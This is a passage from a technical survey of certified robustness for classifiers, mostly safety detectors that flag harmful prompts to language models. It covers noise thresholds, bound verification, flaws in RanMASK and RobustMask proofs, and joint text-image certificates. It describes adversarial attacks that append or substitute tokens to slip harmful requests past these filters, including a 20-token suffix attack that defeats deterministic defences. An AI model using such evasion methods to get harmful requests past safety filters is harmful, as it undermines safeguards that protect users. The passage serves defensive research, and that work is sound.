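Changing the noise usually means retraining the base classifier, since all three research groups train on copies with the same kind of noise. Chen and colleagues avoid retraining by having another model repair each noisy copy before the detector classifies it, which is valid because the repair uses only the copy. They mostly use a diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted text. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, replacing the diffusion model with GPT-4o raised the average radius from 1.82 to 2.76 under masking at β = 0.1, but lowered it from 1.54 to 1.42 under substitution. Substitution leaves no blanks to mark which words need repair, and GPT-4o often changed harmful words into harmless ones. Smaller language models followed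 the repair instructions poorly, and the radius was 0 when Vicuna or Llama-3 made the repairs.

### Thresholds other than one half

Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors that use a threshold τ far below one half, so a harmful prompt is certified against r changes when ρ_r(L) ≥ τ. They build each detector by instructing a language model to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" and to choose "Safe" when in doubt.

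They tested the detectors on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, using a million noisy copies of each and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. For GPT-4o with uniform substitution at β = 0.1, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, the figure given earlier.

With so low a threshold, the radius depends on how close L is to 1. Under masking with β = 0.1, L must be at least 1 − 0.1^r + τ:

| Changed tokens r | L must be at least |
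| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900046 |
| 2 | 0.990046 |
| 3 | 0.999046 |
| 4 | 0.999946 |

Certifying each further token requires roughly one more nine in L, which is why Chen and colleagues needed so many samples. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote gives only L = 0.99954 at 99% confidence, which is too low to certify a radius of 4. They recalculated their results for this sample size, keeping the observed vote shares fixed. Across three detectors, the mean radius fell from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for substitution. With 100,000 copies, the means were the same as with a million.

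They also recalculated the radii for higher thresholds. The second column follows from the masking formula, since 0.1^r has to exceed τ:

| Threshold τ | Largest possible radius, masking | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
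| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising τ to 0.1 removed every certificate in these tests. Stronger noise would allow a higher threshold, but it can hide the few words that make a request harmful. Even with τ at its lowest value, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average radius for Llama-3-8B under masking from 1.82 to 0.94. We therefore need to choose β and τ together.

A low threshold raises the risk of false alarms. At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the detector flags a harmless prompt if as few as 46 in a million of its noisy copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues set τ using harmless prompts from MTBench, a chatbot benchmark, and drew 100,000 noisy copies of each. If none of the copies looks harmful, the 99% upper bound on the prompt's share of harmful votes is 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

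This does not show that false alarms are rare on other prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound covers one prompt at a time and that they chose the threshold on the same prompts they used to check it. The certificate also works in only one direction. The masking bound doesn't rule out that an attacker who changes one token of a harmless prompt could raise its share of harmful votes by 0.9.

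Applying a low threshold also takes a lot of computation. If an attack reduces the share of harmful votes to just above τ, a detector that samples 1,000 copies will get no harmful votes about 95% of the time. To get at least one with 99% probability, it has to classify about 100,000 copies of every prompt.

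## Checking that a bound is valid and how tight it is

A mistake in the derivation can make the bound too high, so that it certifies predictions an attacker can change, or lower than necessary. Checking the bound on inputs small enough to enumerate in full reveals both errors.

### A brute-force test

Take a vocabulary of three items, inputs with three positions, and uniform substitution with β = 0.4. Each position keeps its item with probability 0.6 and shows each of the other two with probability 0.2. There are 27 possible copies, and an attacker can turn a given clean input into 26 others. For each of these 26:

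1. Compute P(z) and Q(z) for all 27 copies directly from the definition of the noise, and check that each set of probabilities adds up to 1.
2. Give the linear program to a standard solver with one unknown per copy, without grouping or sorting anything.
3. Compare the solver's minimum with the formula for ρ_r(p) at many values of p.

At p = 0.9, the results should be:

| Changed positions r | Attacked inputs | Minimum for each |
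| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.364 |

If the solver finds a lower value than the formula gives for any one attack, the formula is invalid. If it finds higher values for every attack of that size, the formula is valid for that size but not tight. If attacks of the same size give different values, the noise lacks the symmetry needed for one calculation to cover them all.

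Chen and colleagues describe their grouped counts as a replacement for brute-force enumeration of every copy, so the two methods must agree wherever both are feasible. The test is also worth repeating at the formula's edge cases, such as V = 2 and p = 1. With masking noise, the blank is a fourth symbol, so there are 64 strings to list. With noise that depends on the word, every clean input needs its own check, which makes 27 × 26 = 702 pairs.

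A second test does not use the linear program. Two positions and three items give nine copies, and therefore 2⁹ = 512 deterministic base classifiers. For each classifier, we compute the clean vote share p and the vote share on each of the eight attacked inputs, and check that no attacked vote share falls below ρ_r(p). This test never uses a likelihood ratio, so it can catch a mistake in how we set up the optimisation.

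Both tests take the noise distribution as given. One can check the program that produces the noise by drawing a million noisy copies of a tiny clean input and a million of an attacked one, then comparing their frequencies with P and Q. A program that looks up a hidden word before replacing it would fail this comparison.

### The conditional vote share in RanMASK

The masking bound p − Δ assumes that every copy showing an altered word voted for the label before the attack and that none does afterwards. In their method, RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues try to tighten this bound by replacing Δ with wΔ, where w is the label's vote share among the clean copies that show at least one of the altered positions. (They call this share β, which here is the noise probability.) For a fixed set of positions, the replacement is valid because an attack cannot remove votes that the label never had.

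w depends on which positions the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimate it by drawing positions at random, discarding the masks that hide all of them, and averaging the label's vote share over the rest. With 200 random sets of positions and 10,000 masks for each, the average was so close to p that they use p in their experiments, and their certification algorithm sets w to the observed vote share.

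The agreement was guaranteed, because the visible words of every mask overlap a random set of r positions with the same probability, Δ. Across all sets of positions, discarding the masks without an overlap therefore removes each mask equally often, and the average of w is exactly p. This holds for every base classifier and every r, so the measurement gives no evidence about whether some choice of positions is far worse than the average.

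A 20-word text with five visible words shows the problem. Suppose the base classifier votes for the label whenever word 1 is visible, which happens with probability 0.25, and on 60% of the other masks. Then

p = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7.

In this example, w is 1 for word 1 and about 0.684 for each of the other 19 words, so its average is 0.7. For one changed word, Δ = 0.25, and the shortcut gives 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.525, which appears to certify the prediction. But if an attacker replaces word 1 with a word that never produces a vote for the label, the label loses all its votes from copies showing word 1. Its vote share falls to 0.45, and it can lose.

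The largest w is never below the average, so the shortcut never requires a higher p than the correct calculation does. It requires p > 1/(2(1 − Δ)) instead of p > 1/2 + Δ. Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of five words on AG News, a dataset of short news articles, with 90% of the words hidden. That median may be too high, because for a 44-word article with four visible words and five altered ones, the shortcut requires p > 0.825 and the correct calculation requires p > 0.894.

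Setting w = 1 makes the step sound and recovers Levine and Feizi's bound. To keep some of the improvement, we have to consider every set of r positions the attacker could choose. For each set, we estimate the share of masks that hide the whole set and still give the label. The attack cannot change the votes from those masks, so the smallest of these shares is a valid bound. We can use the same sample of masks for every set, but each set needs its own lower confidence bound, and we have to divide the permitted error probability by the number of sets.

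A 20-word text has 20 possible sets of one changed word and 190 of two, but a 44-word text has about 1.09 million sets of five. A bound that takes less computation needs only one estimate per position, the share of masks that show the word there and give the label. The bound is p minus the sum of the r largest shares.

If a classifier with p = 0.7 relied on all 20 words equally, w would be 0.7 for each word. The bound for one change would then be 0.525, which validly certifies the prediction, whereas p − Δ = 0.45 does not.

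*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the shortcut when certifying search rankings against an attacker who edits a low-ranked document to push it into the top results. To bound the rise in the document's average relevance score, it estimates a conditional average from random positions and then replaces it with the overall average.

The shortcut is even harder to justify here because the rise depends on the scores of copies that show the attacker's words, and masked copies of the original document contain no information about those words. Unless we know more about the ranking model, the only safe value for the conditional average is 1.

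Liu and colleagues also multiply the bound by 1/C(T, k), the probability of one particular mask of a T-word document, although the average over masks already includes that probability. Suppose a ranking model scores a masked copy 1 if it shows a certain word and 0 otherwise. If five words are visible in each copy, replacing one word of a 20-word document with that word raises the average score from 0 to 0.25. Their theorem allows a rise of at most 0.25/15,504, or about 0.000016. The proof therefore does not support the certificates they report for over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document.

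### Edits that move positions

An L0 certificate compares the clean and attacked inputs position by position, so it depends on what counts as a position. Language models split text into tokens, and a small edit can change where the splits fall. While building an attack, Chen and colleagues found that an extra space was sometimes enough to produce a different token sequence. When they stopped matching the tokens used during optimisation to those the model would receive, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

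In that experiment the new splits hurt the attacker, but they can also help. If a certificate counts tokens, changing one character may alter several tokens and shift all the later ones, which far exceeds a budget of one token. We can avoid this by applying the noise to whole words before splitting them into tokens. The splitting is then part of the base classifier, and the proof holds for any base classifier. The certificate still requires the attacker to replace a word with a single word, because a replacement that contains a space adds a position.

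Text added at the end is easier to handle. Delattre and colleagues pad every prompt to a fixed maximum length with a special symbol, so appending a word replaces one padding symbol. If we pad "I really like the movie" to eight positions, appending two words changes two positions. Inserting "Honestly" at the front still changes six, because every word moves one position to the right and the last one replaces a padding symbol.

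The noise must apply to padding in the same way as to any other position. The defender doesn't know where an attacker's suffix begins, so Chen and colleagues add padding to each prompt and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. Their radius counts substitutions within that padded region and does not cover a suffix of arbitrary length. They also state that their guarantees exclude insertions and deletions.

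Enumeration shows that the usual formula, p − (1 − β^d), gives a valid but unnecessarily low bound for Delattre and colleagues' masking noise when an attacker appends d words. They use the padding symbol as the blank too, so the clean text always shows padding after its last word, whether or not the noise hides those positions. Appending d words therefore makes every possible noisy copy of the clean text β^d times as likely as before, and the exact worst-case vote share is p × β^d. With β = 0.75, d = 2 and p = 0.9, this is 0.506, which is enough for a certificate, while the usual formula gives 0.463.

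### Why separate certificates do not combine

Suppose a classifier takes a list of star ratings and a photograph of the product. We apply substitution noise to the ratings, with V = 5 and β = 0.4, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the photograph. The clean vote share is p = 0.95.

The vote share stays at or above 0.70 if the attacker changes one rating but not the photograph, and at or above 0.67 if the attacker shifts the photograph by a distance of 0.6 but changes no ratings. Each change has a certificate on its own, but an attacker who makes both can lower the vote share to 0.42.

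Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for text and image cannot be combined in general, even when the two kinds of noise are independent. The likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the text ratio and the image ratio. The worst-case base classifier applies a single threshold t to this product, so which noisy images it accepts depends on the noisy text. Separate thresholds for text and image cannot reproduce the set of pairs it accepts.

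Their joint certificate follows from the two calculations we already have. Let the text regions have clean probabilities a_i, attacked probabilities b_i and ratios c_i, and let d be the distance the image moves. In region i, the classifier accepts image noise up to the boundary

u_i = d/2 + (σ²/d) × ln(t/c_i),

measured along the direction of the shift. We choose t so that the clean vote share is right,

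Σ a_i Φ(u_i/σ) = p,

and the worst-case vote share is then

Σ b_i Φ((u_i − d)/σ).

The left side of the first equation increases with t, so bisection finds the solution. In the example, the boundary is about 1.64 for copies that show the original rating, 0.89 for those that show a third rating, and 0.15 for those that show the attacker's rating. The Gaussian noise also removes the need to accept part of a tied group.

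Solving for the distance at which the vote share reaches one half gives the trade-off between the two budgets. With one changed rating, the certificate covers image shifts up to just under 0.45, compared with 0.82 when no ratings change.

Applying the two separate bounds one after the other, as in group privacy, is also valid but guarantees only 0.25, below the exact value of 0.42.

Delattre and colleagues tested the joint certificate on a safety filter for memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. They measured the averages below on about 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, with an attacker who appends tokens to the text:

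| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius applies to an attacker who also appends one token, and the figures use a very low decision threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Joint certification reduced the radius more when the attacker could replace any token in the text, with the average text radius falling from 1.02 for the text-only certificate to 0.33 for the joint one.

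### How far the bound lies from the exact answer

A black-box tight bound can still be far below the true worst case for a particular model.

Lee and colleagues compared the certificate with true robustness on handwritten digits converted to black and white, by trying every possible change of one or two pixels. A 784-pixel image has 784 single changes and 306,936 pairs. At a radius of 1, 95.4% of the digits kept their correct label under every attack, and the certificate covered 92.1%. At a radius of 2, 92.6% kept their label and the certificate covered 77.4%. About 3% of the digits at radius 1 and 15% at radius 2 were therefore robust but not certified.

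The gap widens because the worst-case classifier's errors are concentrated on copies that an attack makes much more common. There is no particular reason for a trained network's errors to fall on those copies.

Exhaustive search is rarely possible for text. A 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 10,000 has about 200,000 versions with one word changed and 19 billion with two, and each needs its own sample of noisy copies. So researchers usually compare the certificate with the best attack they can find. An attack that succeeds within the certified radius points to an error in the proof or program, or to an unlucky sample, but a failed attack gives little information about how tight the bound is.

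Chen and colleagues ran into this limit with a strong attack that appends 20 tokens. It defeated nearly all the deterministic defences they tried, but the randomized ones resisted it on more than 60% of prompts. They consider these figures far too favourable, because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and random noise makes it hard to measure an attack's progress. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 of their examples and broke no certificate, but their attack estimated vote shares from 1,000 copies, too few to determine whether the share of "unsafe" votes was above or below their threshold.

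### Using deterministic outputs

To certify more than the black-box bound allows, we need to know more about the base classifier than p. The weakest assumption is that the classifier always gives the same label to the same copy, which leads to the 0–1 knapsack problem mentioned earlier.

Chen and colleagues also change the constraint, requiring a clean vote share of at least L, the lower confidence bound, instead of exactly p. The change is necessary because there may be no set of whole copies whose clean probabilities add up to exactly L. If three copies have clean probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and L = 0.75, the smallest total of at least L that a deterministic classifier can reach is 0.8.

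The algorithm by Chen and colleagues goes through the copies one at a time and records the lowest attacked probability for each total clean probability reachable so far. Its running time grows with the number of copies times the number of reachable totals, and both can grow exponentially with text length. Chen and colleagues used the fractional version for all their reported certificates.

The improvement is often zero. One example is a list of three ratings with one changed, where V = 5, β = 0.4 and p is at least 0.9. Every copy has a clean probability that is a multiple of 0.001, so p is one too. The worst classifier accepts every copy except some of those that contain the attacker's rating. Those copies have clean probabilities of 0.036, 0.006 and 0.001, and there are enough of each to add up to whatever multiple of 0.001 the classifier must reject. A deterministic classifier can therefore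 reach the fractional bound exactly, even with only 125 copies.

### Exact certificates for decision trees

Knowing the model's structure can help much more. Lee and colleagues also compute the exact worst case for the decision trees described earlier, which test each feature at most once. The trees must have two labels and binary inputs.

The method works from the leaves to the root. For each node and each budget, it finds the lowest vote share the attacker can produce in the subtree below. At a node, the attacker can flip the tested feature, which uses one change and swaps the probabilities of going left and right. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the remaining changes between the two branches. Since no feature appears twice, a change in one branch cannot affect the other, so we can combine the two worst cases.

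In the earlier example of a node, the noise sends a copy right with probability 0.8, the label's vote share is 0.9 on the right and 0.3 on the left, and the total is 0.78. Suppose one change within the right branch could lower its share to 0.5, and one within the left could lower that share to 0.1. The attacker has three options:

- flipping the node's own feature gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42;
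- a change in the right branch gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46;
- a change in the left branch gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The noise flips each feature with probability 0.2. The exact worst case for one change is 0.42, and the black-box bound is 0.78/4 = 0.195.

Lee and colleagues found gaps of this size in decision trees they trained to predict a molecular property from 1,024 yes-or-no features. The exact worst-case probability exceeded the black-box bound by 0.358 on average for one change and by 0.402 for two. The exact calculation depends on restricting the trees to one test per feature, and no comparable shortcut exists for a large language model.

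### Measuring the votes under a second noise

For a model that we can only query, we can measure its vote share under a second noise distribution as well. The method is known as double sampling. If P₂(z) is the probability of copy z under the second noise and p₂ is the vote share measured with it, the linear program gains one constraint:

Σ h(z)P₂(z) = p₂.

The worst classifier for p alone often violates this constraint, and excluding it raises the minimum. The new worst classifier, given by a generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepts copies z for which Q(z) is below λP(z) + μP₂(z). We choose λ and μ, either of which can be negative, to satisfy the two constraints.

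A list with a single rating shows how much this can help. As before, V = 5 and β = 0.4, and the attacker changes a 5 to a 1. The second noise uses β = 0.8, which makes all five ratings equally likely:

| Rating in the copy | Clean, β = 0.4 | Clean, β = 0.8 | Attacked, β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (original) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 (attacker's) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

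If we know only that p = 0.9, the worst classifier rejects every copy that shows a 1, and its vote share under attack is 0.4. That classifier would have a vote share of 0.8 under the second noise. If we measure 0.9 there instead, the worst classifier can reject at most 40% of the copies that show a 1, and it must also reject 10% of those that show a 5 to keep p at 0.9. Its vote share under attack is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75. If we had measured 0.8, the bound would have stayed at 0.4.

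On longer inputs, this helps less and takes more calculation. The ratio of P₂ to P depends on how many positions in the whole copy differ from the clean input, so the unaltered positions no longer cancel. For random subsets, a second distribution with a different number of visible words does not help, because the two distributions never produce the same copy.

Sampling also becomes more demanding because overestimating p₂ can be as harmful as underestimating it. Both vote shares therefore generally need two-sided intervals, and the linear program must allow every value inside them.

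Chen and colleagues propose a related extension that takes its additional constraints from the vote shares of other reference inputs under the same noise. They point out that sorting copies by a single ratio no longer solves the problem when there are several constraints, and they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

### When a few words carry the meaning

Extra knowledge cannot justify certifying a label that ought to change. The limit that Chen and colleagues give for harmful prompts, mentioned earlier, follows from this. A correct judge has a radius of at most K − 1, where K is the smallest number of tokens whose information an attacker must remove to eliminate the harmful meaning. For example, K = 2 if a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, and each takes one token.

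A detector can have a larger radius if it disagrees with the judge and keeps outputting "harmful" after the harmful meaning is gone. The definition of K also requires the information itself to disappear, so replacing a word with a synonym does not count.

A second limit comes from the noise. If the noise hides or replaces each token independently with probability β, it removes all K critical tokens with probability β^K. Chen and colleagues assume that the detector never votes "harmful" in that case, which gives

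p ≤ 1 − β^K.

Substituting this largest possible p into the certificate gives an upper limit on the radius for a given noise level and threshold τ. Under masking, certifying r changes requires β^r ≥ 1 − p + τ. The right side is at least β^K + τ, so r must be smaller than K. The noise and the judge therefore lead to the same limit.

The assumption is strong when τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Random replacements occasionally create a harmful request, and a detector may react to the tone of the remaining text. Even a small share of votes caused in these ways could matter at that threshold.

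To apply the limits, Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for each of their 50 prompts. The average of K − 1 was 2.12, barely above the certified radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o with substitution, so a better proof could increase that radius very little. A certified radius well above K − 1 would be a reason to recheck the detector, the estimate of K and the derivation.

Repeating a request makes the meaning harder to remove, because the attacker has to eliminate it from every repetition. For Llama-3-8B, substitution with β = 0.25 gave these averages:

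| Times written | Limit from meaning | Limit from noise | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

The certified radius stays within about 1.3 tokens of the noise limit throughout, while the limit from meaning grows much larger. Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the noise treating every token alike, which makes it more likely to remove critical information from longer prompts. Their formula suggests instead that the choice of β and τ limits the radius. With five repetitions, K averages about 16, and the probability that the noise removes that many tokens together is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the largest possible p is practically 1.
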